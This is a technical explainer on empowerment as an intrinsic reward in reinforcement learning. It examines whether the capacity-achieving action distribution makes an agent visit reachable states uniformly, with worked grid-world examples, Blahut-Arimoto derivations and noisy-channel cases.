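# Empowerment and uniform state visits: when maximising mutual information makes an agent cover its state space

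## What empowerment measures and what "uniform visits" can mean

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence an agent's actions can have on its later state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a utility function that would suit any body in any environment, so that nobody has to design a new one for each task. They set out the same idea that year in a companion paper, *Empowerment*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, later used it as an intrinsic reward, a signal the agent computes for itself when the environment supplies none.

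Ten years later, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) wrote in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the random way of choosing actions found when computing empowerment also explores the reachable states uniformly. If this holds generally, computing empowerment also provides a way to make an agent cover its surroundings. Whether it does depends on what counts as a visit, which we can specify only after defining some terms.

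### States, actions and a grid

At each time step, an agent in state s takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A world is deterministic if every action in every state has exactly one possible next state.

The usual toy example is a grid world, in which the state is the cell the agent stands in. Klyubin and colleagues used an infinite square grid with five actions: left, right, forward, back and do nothing. After one step the agent can be in any of 5 cells, after two steps in any of 13, and after K steps in any of 2K² + 2K + 1. K is the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The cells the agent can end in after exactly K steps form the reachable set of its start state s, and n(s) is the size of that set. Without the "do nothing" action, an agent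 that must take exactly two steps cannot end in a cell that shares an edge with its starting cell, so it can reach only 9 cells instead of 13.

### From entropy to mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Scarlett (2025) proves in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes on information theory, that entropy is at most log₂ N when there are N possible outcomes, and that only the uniform distribution reaches that maximum. The uniformity claim depends on this property.

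Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For example, a robot in a corridor of two cells can issue the command "go to the left cell" or "go to the right cell", but one time in ten the command fails and the robot ends up in the other cell. Knowing the command leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about where the robot is.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

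D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is 0.531 bits from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin and 0.737 bits in the opposite order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When Q is uniform over N outcomes, the divergence equals log₂ N − H(P), the amount by which the entropy of P falls short of its maximum. This single number measures how far an agent's visits are from uniform.

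Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If the robot picks its commands by tossing a fair coin, it ends in each cell half the time, and the mutual information between command and cell is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if the commands always worked and 0 if they had no effect. The same 0.531 appeared earlier as a KL divergence because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes for one command and the distribution for all commands pooled.

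Mutual information is symmetric: X tells as much about Y as Y does about X. Write A for a sequence of K actions, S' for the state the agent is in after the last of them (its end state) and s for the start. Then there are two ways to expand the same quantity:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)

I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s)

The first line is the spread of end states minus the part of that spread that the actions do not determine. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term is high when the agent can reach a large and diverse set of states, and that the second term favours actions with predictable outcomes. An agent can do well on both terms while staying in a fairly small area, provided it can switch between many states there. The second line is the variety of action sequences minus the uncertainty that remains about which sequence the agent took once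 the end state is known.

The two expansions give the same result in a small example. Suppose a robot whose commands always work starts in the left cell of the two-cell corridor and goes left, stays or goes right with probability 1/3 each. Going left only bumps it into the wall, so it ends in the left cell with probability 2/3. In the first expansion, the end state has 0.918 bits of entropy, and nothing is subtracted because the action determines the end state. In the second, the choice among three actions has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of entropy. When the robot ends in the left cell, two actions are equally likely to have put it there, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens two times in three, so the expansion subtracts 0.667 bits for the variety among actions that lead to the same place, which again gives 0.918.

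### Actions as a message, the later state as its reception

Communication theory has a sender who chooses a symbol x, a receiver who gets a symbol y, and a channel between them that turns x into y with probability p(y|x). The sender cannot change the noise. The sender can only decide how often to use each symbol, and channel capacity is the best that any such decision can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

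In the corridor where one command in ten goes wrong, a robot that chooses "right" nine times in ten transmits only 0.211 bits. Choosing left and right equally often transmits 0.531 bits, which is the maximum and therefore the channel's capacity. Mutual information depends on both the channel and how often the robot chooses each command, whereas capacity depends only on the channel.

Klyubin and colleagues put the agent on both ends of the line. Its actuators are the sender, the environment is the channel, and its own sensors, n steps later, are the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. In the notation of Mohamed and Rezende, for an agent that observes the full state,

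E(s) = max over ω of I(A;S'|s)

Here the source distribution ω(a|s) is the probability that the agent would choose the K-step action sequence a from state s. An optimal source distribution attains the maximum. For the robot in the left cell beside the wall, going right half the time raises the mutual information from 0.918 bits to 1 bit, however the robot divides the other half between bumping the wall and staying put.

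An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has an empowerment of zero. On the open grid, n-step empowerment is log₂ (2n² + 2n + 1), which is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. In any deterministic world with finitely many end states, empowerment equals log₂ n(s), where n(s) is the number of end states the agent can reach from s, as the derivation of the optimal source distribution will show.

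Only the end state enters the formula, so the cells the agent crosses on the way are not counted. The agent also fixes the whole action sequence before the first step and gets no feedback while carrying it out. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this selection as "blind". They compare calculating empowerment to removing an agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. Empowerment depends on the state, the world's dynamics and the horizon, not on how the agent actually behaves, so two agents with opposite habits have the same empowerment in the same cell if their bodies are alike.

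Later authors define the channel's input and output differently. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some take the input to be the next action, some a sequence of actions and some a whole policy that reacts to events, and that they also differ on when to sample the future state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. "Potential empowerment" is the capacity, the most mutual information an agent could achieve from a state. "Effective empowerment" is the mutual information that a given set of behaviours achieves. Here, "empowerment" alone means the capacity.

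### The claim, and who acts on it

Mohamed and Rezende write that the optimal source distribution "allows for uniform exploration of the state space reachable at horizon K", but add that this policy is "not what is used by the agent for acting". The agent uses the distribution for internal planning, to calculate each state's empowerment. To act, it follows a different policy, which responds to its current state and treats those empowerment values as rewards.

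The wording of the claim becomes looser as their paper goes on. In their list of possible behaviour policies, the exploration is uniform over "the state space", with no mention of the horizon, and the appendix ends with an agent that explores "all states" uniformly. But the derivation in the appendix only shows that, in a discrete, deterministic world, an agent that draws its K-step sequences from the optimal source distribution reaches the terminal states of those sequences equally often.

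They say the source distribution "can also be used" as a behaviour policy, though with a large variance, and leave the merits of doing so to further research. Similarly, in 2005 Klyubin and colleagues described the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow to put as much information as possible into its sensors.

Most of the literature separates the distribution that attains the capacity from the one that governs the agent's actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state this distinction in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. They add that empowerment is "not designed to explore": it identifies preferred states once the local dynamics are known, and an agent in a highly empowered state has no reason to learn about the rest of the world. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) raises the practical objection that the optimal source distribution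 may include many action sequences that end badly. Instead, the agent usually computes the empowerment of each state one step away and moves to the state with the highest value. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses the same greedy rule and explicitly distinguishes the resulting behaviour from the distribution used to calculate empowerment.

The uniformity claim concerns a sampling agent, which draws action sequences from the optimal source distribution and carries them out. Most published "empowerment-maximising" agents are instead seeking agents, which treat the empowerment of each state as a reward and head for states where it is high.

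### Four things "uniform" could describe

For example, an agent might start in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a horizon of two steps and the actions left, stay and right. If it draws the sequence "right, right", it moves through cell 4 to cell 5, and the definition of a visit determines which cells on this path are counted.

1. End states of one plan. The observer writes down cell 5, puts the agent back in cell 3 and lets it draw again. Visits are uniform if each of the n(s) = 5 reachable cells turns up a fifth of the time. The distribution at issue is p(s'|s), the sum over all sequences of ω(a|s) p(s'|a,s).

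2. States passed on the way. The observer writes down cells 4 and 5, and averages over every step of the plan. Cell 4 has no place in the formula for empowerment, so whatever evenness shows up in this count is not something the maximisation aimed at.

3. Long-run occupancy. Nobody puts the agent back. It continues from cell 5, where the reachable set is different and so is the optimal source distribution, and the observer records the share of time it spends in each cell. The usual formula discounts later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

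   p(s₊ = s | s₀) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(sₜ = s | s₀), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This equals the probability of finding the agent in s at a random stopping time, which for γ = 0.9 comes after nine steps on average. *The Geometry of Empowerment* starts the sum at t = 0, so with γ = 0.9 the start state receives a tenth of the total before the agent moves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* starts the sum one step later. Occupancy also depends on whether the agent is a sampling agent or a seeking agent.

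4. The average over a set of learned skills. A skill is a policy with a label z, so that the agent behaves differently for different labels and can react to what happens. One skill might walk to cell 1 and stay there while another does the same at cell 5. The observer then has to choose between the occupancy of each skill alone and the occupancy averaged over labels, which Ji and colleagues write as p(s₊|s₀), the distribution one sees without knowing which skill is running. In *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024), wide coverage is a requirement on the full set of skills, alongside the requirement that one can still tell the skills apart.

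A definition of uniform visits must also specify which states they are uniform over. In the five-cell corridor, an agent starting in the middle can reach every cell in two steps, so the reachable states are the whole state space. On a 100 by 100 grid, an agent that starts well away from the edges with a horizon of five can end in only 61 of the 10,000 cells, and a uniform distribution over those 61 assigns zero probability to the other 9,939.

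Whether the agent visits states uniformly depends on which of the four counts is used. Mohamed and Rezende derive the answer for the first, the end states of a single plan in a deterministic world, where the optimal source distribution can be worked out by hand.

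## Computing the optimal action distribution in a deterministic grid world

In a deterministic world, the start state and the action sequence together determine the end state. An observer who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about where the agent ends, so H(S'|A,s) = 0 and the mutual information has only one term:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s)

The agent can end in n(s) different states, so the entropy of the end state is at most log₂ n(s), with equality only when all n(s) states are equally likely. The agent can attain this bound by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and drawing each one with probability 1/n(s). Empowerment is therefore exactly log₂ n(s), and every source distribution that attains it makes the end states equally likely. Salge and colleagues give this argument in their 2013 introduction to the field.

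The argument also applies to an agent that is only close to the optimum. Its shortfall from empowerment, log₂ n(s) − H(S'|s), is the KL divergence from its end-state distribution to the uniform distribution. If this shortfall is at most 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any set of end states is within 6 percentage points of its probability under the uniform distribution.

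The proof determines the optimal distribution over end states, but only partly determines the distribution over action sequences. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that sequences with the same outcome form an equivalence class, which the agent can treat as a single "meta-action". Each class must have a total probability of 1/n(s), which the agent may divide among its members in any way. More generally, Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, note that a channel can have many optimal input distributions and that any mixture of them is also optimal. *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels* (2016) states that all of them produce the same output distribution. This also holds for noisy channels, although the shared output distribution need not be uniform.

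### Twenty-five sequences, thirteen cells

In the open grid with four moves and "stay", a horizon of two steps gives 5² = 25 action sequences. Five end in the start cell: "stay, stay" and the four that step out and come back. Two sequences lead to each cell that shares an edge with the start (for example, "stay, right" and "right, stay"), and two lead to each diagonal neighbour (for example, "right, forward" and "forward, right"). Only one leads to each tip, a cell two steps away in a straight line.

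| End cell | Cells of this kind | Sequences per cell | Chance per cell, all sequences equally likely | Chance per cell, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1/13 ≈ 0.077 |
| Sharing an edge with the start | 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 1/13 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 1/13 |
| Tip | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 1/13 |

An agent that picks its actions at random is five times as likely to end where it began as at any given tip. The entropy of its end states is 3.54 bits, which is 0.16 bits below the empowerment of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. This difference is the divergence of the end-state distribution from uniform.

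Mohamed and Rezende correct the imbalance by counting paths. Let n(a,s) be the number of sequences, including a itself, that end in the same state as a. Give each sequence the weight 1/n(a,s). The weights in each class then add up to 1, so the weights of all sequences add up to n(s), and the source distribution is

ω(a|s) = 1 / (n(s) · n(a,s))

On the grid, each of the five sequences that end at the start has probability 1/65, each sequence that ends at one of the eight cells around it has 1/26, and each sequence that ends at a tip has 1/13.

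Choosing action sequences uniformly is optimal only if the same number of sequences leads to each end state. Mohamed and Rezende require every sequence to end in a different state, which is stricter than necessary. In a corridor of two cells with the actions left and right, for example, the last action alone determines where the agent ends. Two of the four two-step sequences lead to each cell, so choosing actions uniformly at random already makes the end states uniform.

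Path counting is one of many optimal solutions, which can differ in the cells the agent crosses before its end state. Under path counting, the agent on the open grid is still in its start cell after the first step 17% of the time. If it instead uses one sequence per end cell and waits first whenever it can, for example "stay, stay" for the start cell and "stay, right" for the cell on the right, it is still in the start cell after one step 5 times in 13, or 38% of the time. If it always moves first, for example "left, right" for the start cell and "right, stay" for the cell on the right, it is never in the start cell after one step. All three agents have 3.70 bits of mutual information and the same distribution of end states. An engineer who cares about which cells an agent crosses must therefore use another criterion to choose among the optimal source distributions.

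### Longer horizons, and the grid without "stay"

There are 4d cells at a grid distance of d steps from the start, for d ≥ 1. An agent with a horizon of n can end in any cell within n steps, since it can use "stay" for any spare steps. Including the start cell, this gives 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is Klyubin and colleagues' formula for the open grid.

The gap between random actions and the optimum widens with the horizon:

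| Horizon | Sequences | Reachable cells | Bits, all sequences equally likely | Bits, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.25 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.07 | 5.93 |

At a horizon of five, 221 action sequences lead back to the start, and still only one leads to each tip. Random actions give 5.07 bits, the same as spreading visits evenly over about 34 of the 61 reachable cells.

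Without "stay", a two-step plan can end in only 9 of the 13 cells. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so after two moves it is back on its starting colour. Of the 16 two-step sequences, four end at the start, two at each diagonal neighbour and one at each tip. Empowerment falls to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Under the optimal source distribution, the agent ends in each of the nine cells with probability 1/9 and never ends in the four cells next to the start, although every plan passes through one of them.

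A longer horizon does not fix this. With K moves and no "stay", the agent can end in (K + 1)² cells, all of one colour. Three moves reach 16 cells, none of which has the colour of the start. Walls can break the pattern in worlds where a blocked agent stays put, because bumping into a wall then works as a "stay" action. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* describes a variant, "aggregated empowerment", that also counts the states along the way, and notes that it is a somewhat different quantity from empowerment. With two moves, this variant would count all 13 cells.

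### What the maximisation adds

Computing the mutual information for uniformly random actions is simpler than searching for the optimal source distribution, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, almost as low as if all the actions had the same effect. The optimal source distribution gives the action leading to state 2 a probability of 1/2, which yields 1 bit, the correct value for two distinguishable options. For exploration, this reduces the average number of attempts needed to first reach state 2 from 100 to two.

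The maximisation can assign zero probability to actions that have the same outcome, as Jung and colleagues describe, but it does not have to. Path counting gives each of the 99 equivalent actions a probability of 1/198, and any other division of their combined probability of 1/2 is also optimal.

The number of redundant action sequences also grows with the horizon. In another example from the same paper, an agent with two actions can fall into a state that it can never leave. Mutual information can be expressed as an equivalent number of equally likely end states. Under uniform random actions from one start state, this number falls from 2 at a horizon of one step to 1.75, 1.45, 1.26 and 1.14 at horizons of two to five. These values fit a world in which only one of the 2^K sequences of length K avoids the trap. The optimal source distribution keeps the number at 2 for every horizon because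 it gives that sequence half of the probability.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Path counting works only in deterministic worlds. The general method for finding a channel's capacity is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts from any source distribution that gives every sequence nonzero probability and repeats three operations.

1. Pool the outcomes of all sequences: q(s') = Σ ω(a|s) p(s'|a,s), summed over a.
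2. For each sequence, compute d(a), the KL divergence from that sequence's own outcomes to the pooled outcomes.
3. Multiply the sequence's old weight by 2^d(a), with d(a) in bits, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

The algorithm increases the probability of a sequence if its outcomes differ markedly from those of the agent's other sequences. It converges when every sequence in use has the same divergence, which equals the capacity, and no unused sequence has a larger divergence.

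In a deterministic world, let T(s,a) be the state in which sequence a ends. The sequence produces that state with certainty, so its divergence is log₂ (1/q(T(s,a))), and the multiplier in the third operation is simply 1/q(T(s,a)). The update becomes

ωₖ₊₁(a|s) = ωₖ(a|s) / (Z · qₖ(T(s,a)))

where Z rescales the weights and qₖ(s') is the sum of ωₖ over all sequences that end in s'.

This update reaches the optimum in one step. The old weights of all sequences that end in a state s' sum to qₖ(s'). The update divides each weight by qₖ(s') and by Z, so the new weights sum to 1/Z. This sum is the same for every reachable state, so the end states are uniformly distributed and Z equals n(s). A further update would change nothing, because it would divide all weights by the same number and then rescale them. Uniform starting weights give the path-counting solution. On the 13-cell grid, each of the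 five sequences that end in the starting cell has an initial weight of 1/25. Dividing by 0.20 gives 1/5, and dividing by Z = 13 gives 1/65.

Other starting weights lead to other optimal source distributions, because the update preserves the proportions within each class. No starting weight should be zero, however, because the algorithm cannot turn a zero probability into a positive one, as Salge and colleagues warn. If the only sequence that reaches one tip of the grid has a starting weight of zero, the algorithm spreads the end states evenly over the other 12 cells and stops at 3.58 bits.

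In the update printed in Mohamed and Rezende's appendix, Equation 9 has 1 in the numerator where the old weight, ωₖ(a|s), should be. This is very likely a misprint, because a later formula in the same appendix, for an estimate from samples, includes the old weight. From a uniform start, the omission makes no difference in the first round, since all the old weights are equal and rescaling removes them. In the second round, the path-counting weights in each class add up to the same total, so the printed formula gives every sequence the same weight again and the agent returns to random actions. It would keep alternating between the two distributions forever, with the start cell's probability jumping between 0.20 and 1/13. Mohamed and Rezende say that the path-counting solution is a fixed point, which is true only with the old weight restored. The omission does not affect their conclusion. Salge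 and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, Fasoulakis and colleagues, and Tavakoli, Nguyen and Bose (2026), in *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels*, all print the update with the old weight.

The versions by Salge and colleagues and by Tavakoli and colleagues also have a smaller problem, which is that they specify base-2 logarithms but write the multiplier as exp(d), which requires natural logarithms. Code that follows both will overshoot. On the 13-cell grid, the first update would lower the start cell's probability from 0.20 to 0.047 instead of 0.077, and later updates would oscillate around the right value with shrinking errors.

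The algorithm finishes in one round in a deterministic world, but channels in general may need more. Fasoulakis and colleagues cite Arimoto's bound, under which the error after t rounds is at most of the order of log(m)/t, where m is the number of inputs. They prove that for a fixed tolerance ε, the number of rounds need only grow like log(log(m)/ε). An agent with N actions and a horizon of K steps has m = N^K inputs, so log(m) grows only in proportion to K. The amount of computation per round is therefore usually a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Mohamed and Rezende put the algorithm's complexity at the order of N^K · S², where S is the number of states.

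### Listing states instead of sequences

With 12 actions, there are 61,917,364,224 sequences of ten steps. In a deterministic world, an agent that can simulate its actions does not need to try every sequence, because the optimum depends only on which states it can reach. It starts with a set containing only s. At each of K steps, it applies every action to every state in the set, and the distinct results form the next set. On the open grid with a horizon of ten, this takes 3,350 simulated steps, compared with 9,765,625 possible sequences.

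To act as a sampling agent, it then picks one of the n(s) states in the final set at random and follows a path to it. This requires storing, for each state at each step, one earlier state and an action that leads from there to the current one. If it also stores the number of sequences that reach each state, it can reproduce the path-counting distribution by working backwards from the target, picking each earlier state and the action that leads on from it with probability proportional to the number of sequences that reach that earlier state.

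The shortcut relies on merging sequences that reach the same state, where the state must include everything that affects what happens next. If an agent can move blocks, two sequences may put it in the same cell but leave the blocks in different places. The calculation must keep such sequences separate until the last step, even if only the agent's position counts as the outcome. The number of block arrangements can grow almost as fast as the number of sequences.

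Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, faced this problem in a three-dimensional block world. Their agent had 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, which makes about 15 million billion sequences. They used what they call sparse sampling, in which they drew 1,000 sequences at random, simulated them, counted the distinct positions where they ended, and took the logarithm of that count. In a deterministic world, one sampled sequence that ends in a state proves that the agent can reach it.

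The estimate can only be too low, since the agent may miss states but cannot invent them. If p(s') is the chance that a random sequence ends in s', then m samples find on average

n(s) − Σ (1 − p(s'))^m

states, summed over the reachable set. Salge and colleagues compared several worlds with ten outcomes each. If all ten are equally likely, 50 samples find nearly all of them. If one outcome has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the formula gives an average of only 6.7 states after 100 samples. They present the formula as an approximation, but for independent draws the average count is exact. The error comes in afterwards, when they take the logarithm of an average instead of the average of the logarithms.

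The loss is often tolerable for measuring empowerment. On the open grid with a horizon of five, 1,000 samples reach about 55 of the 61 cells, which gives an estimate of roughly 5.8 bits instead of 5.93. The loss is more serious for coverage, because the missing cells lie at the rim, where few sequences lead. 1,000 samples have only a 27% chance of including a given tip, and a sampling agent that spreads its visits evenly over the cells it has found will never aim for a tip it has missed.

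Narrow passages make this much worse. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* tests an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a bridge to a much larger area. To cross, the agent must start with one specific sequence of four actions out of 12⁴ = 20,736. With at most 10,000 simulated steps per decision, an agent using plain random sampling headed for the bridge in 2% of 100 runs. The paper instead uses a tree search that returns more often to first actions that have already led to many distinct end states. The best version also tries every possible last action, counts states along the way, and favours branches that add states no other branch has found. It chose the bridge in 52% of runs.

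## Checking the result when actions have random outcomes

The proof of uniform end states relied on H(S'|A,s) being zero. If actions have random outcomes, this term is positive, and the agent has to maximise the whole difference:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)

The second term, which is subtracted from the first, measures how unpredictable the outcomes are once the action sequence is known. It averages the entropy of each sequence's outcomes, weighted by how often the agent chooses that sequence. A sequence that always ends in the same cell has an entropy of 0 bits, one that ends in either of two cells with equal probability has 1 bit, and one that ends in any of four cells with equal probability has 2 bits. Using unpredictable sequences to spread the agent's visits can raise the first term, but it also raises the second.

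### Conditions for an optimum

As in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, q(s') is the pooled distribution of end states and d(a) is the KL divergence from the outcomes of sequence a to q. The mutual information is the weighted average of d(a). A source distribution is optimal if and only if

d(a) = C for every sequence the agent uses

d(a) ≤ C for every sequence it does not use

where C is the capacity, and therefore the empowerment. The pooled distribution at the optimum is called q*.

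MIT's *Lecture 8*, from a 2010 course on information theory, proves these conditions from the fact that mutual information is a concave function of the source distribution, so any local maximum is also global. The rate at which mutual information changes with the probability of sequence a is d(a) minus a constant that is the same for every sequence. If one sequence had a larger divergence than another that the agent uses, the agent could increase mutual information by moving a little probability from the second to the first. No such move is possible at the optimum, so all sequences in use have the same divergence. The average of these divergences is C, so each one equals C.

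Ji and colleagues interpret this geometrically and prove the interpretation for policies that react to events. The distribution q* is the centre of the achievable outcome distributions, meaning that its largest divergence from any of them is as small as possible, and empowerment is the radius. An engineer can use d(a) to decide when to stop the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. At any round, the average d(a) is a lower bound on the capacity and the largest d(a) is an upper bound, so the remaining error is at most the gap between them.

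In a finite world, the conditions also imply that q* gives positive probability to every state the agent can reach at the horizon, even by luck, though that probability can be very small. If q* gave zero probability to a state that some sequence can reach, that sequence's divergence would be infinite. This would violate the conditions, which limit the divergence of every sequence, used or unused, to at most C.

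For a state that a sequence in use reaches with certainty, the conditions give the exact probability. The divergence of that sequence is log₂ (1/q*(s')), which must equal C, so

q*(s') = 2^(−C)

In a deterministic world, each of the n(s) reachable states has probability 2^-C. These probabilities add up to 1, so each is 1/n(s), and uniform visits follow as a special case. With noise, a reliably reached state still has probability 2^-C, as if there were 2^C equally likely states. Jung and colleagues call 2^C the effective number of successor states.

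If the agent has a reliable sequence but does not use it, the second condition still guarantees the state a probability of at least 2^(−C). In Jung and colleagues' taxi world, a taxi drives around a 5 by 5 grid, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. It also has pick-up and drop-off actions, which do nothing when their conditions are not met. At least one of the two always does nothing, so the taxi can always stay where it is with certainty. The three-step empowerment values they plot range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or 2.24 to 3.97 bits. An optimal source distribution must therefore return the taxi to its current state at least 21% of the time in the least empowered of these states and at least 6% of the time in the most empowered.

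A state can get a share of visits far above 2^(−C) if failed actions lead there. Suppose eight commands lead to eight different cells, but each fails half the time and drops the agent into a pit. A ninth command always jumps into the pit. The agent maximises mutual information by using the first eight commands equally often, which gives a capacity of 1.5 bits. The pit then gets half of all visits and each cell gets a sixteenth. The ninth command has a divergence of only 1 bit, which is less than the capacity, so the agent never uses it.

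According to MIT's notes, at least one optimal source distribution uses no more action sequences than there are end states. On a noisy grid with 13 reachable cells, an agent with 25 two-step sequences therefore needs at most 13 of them to maximise mutual information.

### Three small worlds

Visits can stay uniform even when actions have random outcomes. In a ring of three cells with one action aimed at each, suppose an action reaches its target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two cells with probability 0.1. Every action then has an outcome entropy of 0.92 bits, so the agent can increase the mutual information only by increasing the entropy of the next cell. That entropy is highest when the agent uses all three actions equally often, which makes the visits uniform. The capacity is log₂ 3 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the same ring without noise, where visits are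 also uniform.

The result changes when one action is less predictable than another. Suppose action A always leads to cell X, while action B leads to X or Y with equal probability. If the agent uses B a fraction w of the time, it visits Y with probability w/2, and the mutual information is the entropy of its visits minus w bits. Raising the probability of Y slightly requires raising w by twice as much, which subtracts 2 bits per unit of probability. It also raises the entropy by log₂(q(X)/q(Y)) bits per unit, where q is the probability of visiting each cell. Mutual information is highest when these two rates are equal, which happens when X is four times as likely as Y.

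The agent therefore uses B 40% of the time and visits X and Y in a ratio of 80 to 20. The optimality conditions confirm this:

d(A) = log₂ (1/0.8) = 0.32

d(B) = 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.2) = 0.32

So C = 0.32 bits, and X, which A reaches with certainty, gets 2^(−0.32) = 0.8 of the visits. The agent can visit both cells equally only by using B every time. Its action is then always the same, so the mutual information, which empowerment maximises, is zero.

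If B's chance of reaching Y drops further, to one in ten, the optimal agent still chooses B 37% of the time but Y gets only 3.7% of the visits, so how often an agent tries to reach a state is a poor guide to how often it gets there.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm also needs more than one round for this example. When B succeeds half the time, equal starting weights give divergences of 0.42 bits for A and 0.21 bits for B, so the capacity must lie between 0.31 bits (their average) and 0.42 bits (the larger of the two). After one update, the bounds are 0.317 and 0.381 bits, and the weight of B has fallen from 50% to 46%. It eventually converges to 40%.

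In the third world, one action always leads to cell 1, another always leads to cell 2, and a third drops the agent at random in a room of four cells. No two actions share an outcome, so the end state identifies the action. Mutual information is highest when the agent takes each action a third of the time, which gives a capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Cells 1 and 2 then each get 1/3 of the visits, and each cell of the room gets 1/12.

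To visit all six cells equally, the agent would have to enter the room two-thirds of the time, which would lower its mutual information by 0.33 bits, to 1.25. The room's size does not affect the optimum, because the agent cannot choose among the room's cells and so the room counts as a single option. With 400 cells instead of four, the agent would still enter the room a third of the time, and each cell in it would get 1/1,200 of the visits.

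This can be an advantage, because an agent rewarded only for the entropy of its visits would spend more and more time in the room as the room grew, although it controls nothing there. But it is a problem for an agent that needs data from every cell, because the optimal source distribution will sample each of the 400 cells very rarely.

Ji and colleagues make a similar comparison between two starting points. From the first, an agent can reach two states with high reliability, while from the second it can aim at three states but often lands in the wrong one. In their example, the first has higher empowerment, but the second lets the agent adapt better to randomly placed rewards. In the ring above, three cells with 80% accuracy give 0.66 bits, less than the 1 bit from two cells that the agent can always reach. The accuracy would have to be about 90% for the three cells to give higher empowerment.

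### When visits stay uniform

The lecture notes from MIT call a channel symmetric if its outputs can be split into groups where, within each group, every input has the same list of probabilities across outputs, in some order, and every output has the same list across inputs, in some order. For such a channel, choosing all inputs equally often maximises mutual information. All outputs are then guaranteed to be equally likely only if there is a single group, although the notes state this for every symmetric channel.

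For example, suppose a robot can go to a left or a right cell, and either command drops it into a pit 20% of the time. The two cells form one group and the pit another, so the channel is symmetric by this definition. To maximise mutual information, the robot should use both commands equally often, but it then visits each cell 40% of the time and the pit 20%. Visits are uniform on the ring because it has a single group.

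The optimality conditions give a more general test. If q is uniform over n reachable states, the divergence of a sequence is log₂ n minus the entropy of its outcomes. The conditions then require that every sequence the agent uses has the same outcome entropy and that no other sequence has a lower one. So the optimal end states are uniform exactly when the agent can make them uniform using only its most predictable sequences. This is always possible in a deterministic world, where every sequence is equally predictable. It is not possible in the second and third worlds above, because the most predictable actions do not reach every cell.

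*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses noise that makes a good test case for larger grids. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side of it with probability 0.1. On an open grid with four moves and no "stay", the one-step channel is symmetric with a single group, so the agent visits its four neighbours equally often, and the capacity is 2 − 0.92 = 1.08 bits.

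Over two steps the test fails. Moving twice in the same direction has an outcome entropy of 1.50 bits, compared with 1.61 for a turn and 1.69 for going out and back. Straight sequences alone cannot spread the visits evenly over all nine reachable cells. Solving the optimality conditions gives the following distribution:

| End cell | Cells of this kind | Chance per cell, random actions | Chance per cell, optimum without slips | Chance per cell, optimum with slips |
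|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 4 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Tip | 4 | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.120 |

The slips cut empowerment almost in half, from 3.17 to 1.62 bits, but the visits remain nearly uniform, with entropy only 0.004 bits below the maximum. An agent required to make its visits exactly uniform would lose about 0.004 bits of mutual information. The noise here is substantial but affects all sequences to a similar degree, whereas the 0.33 bits in the third world came from a large difference in predictability between actions.

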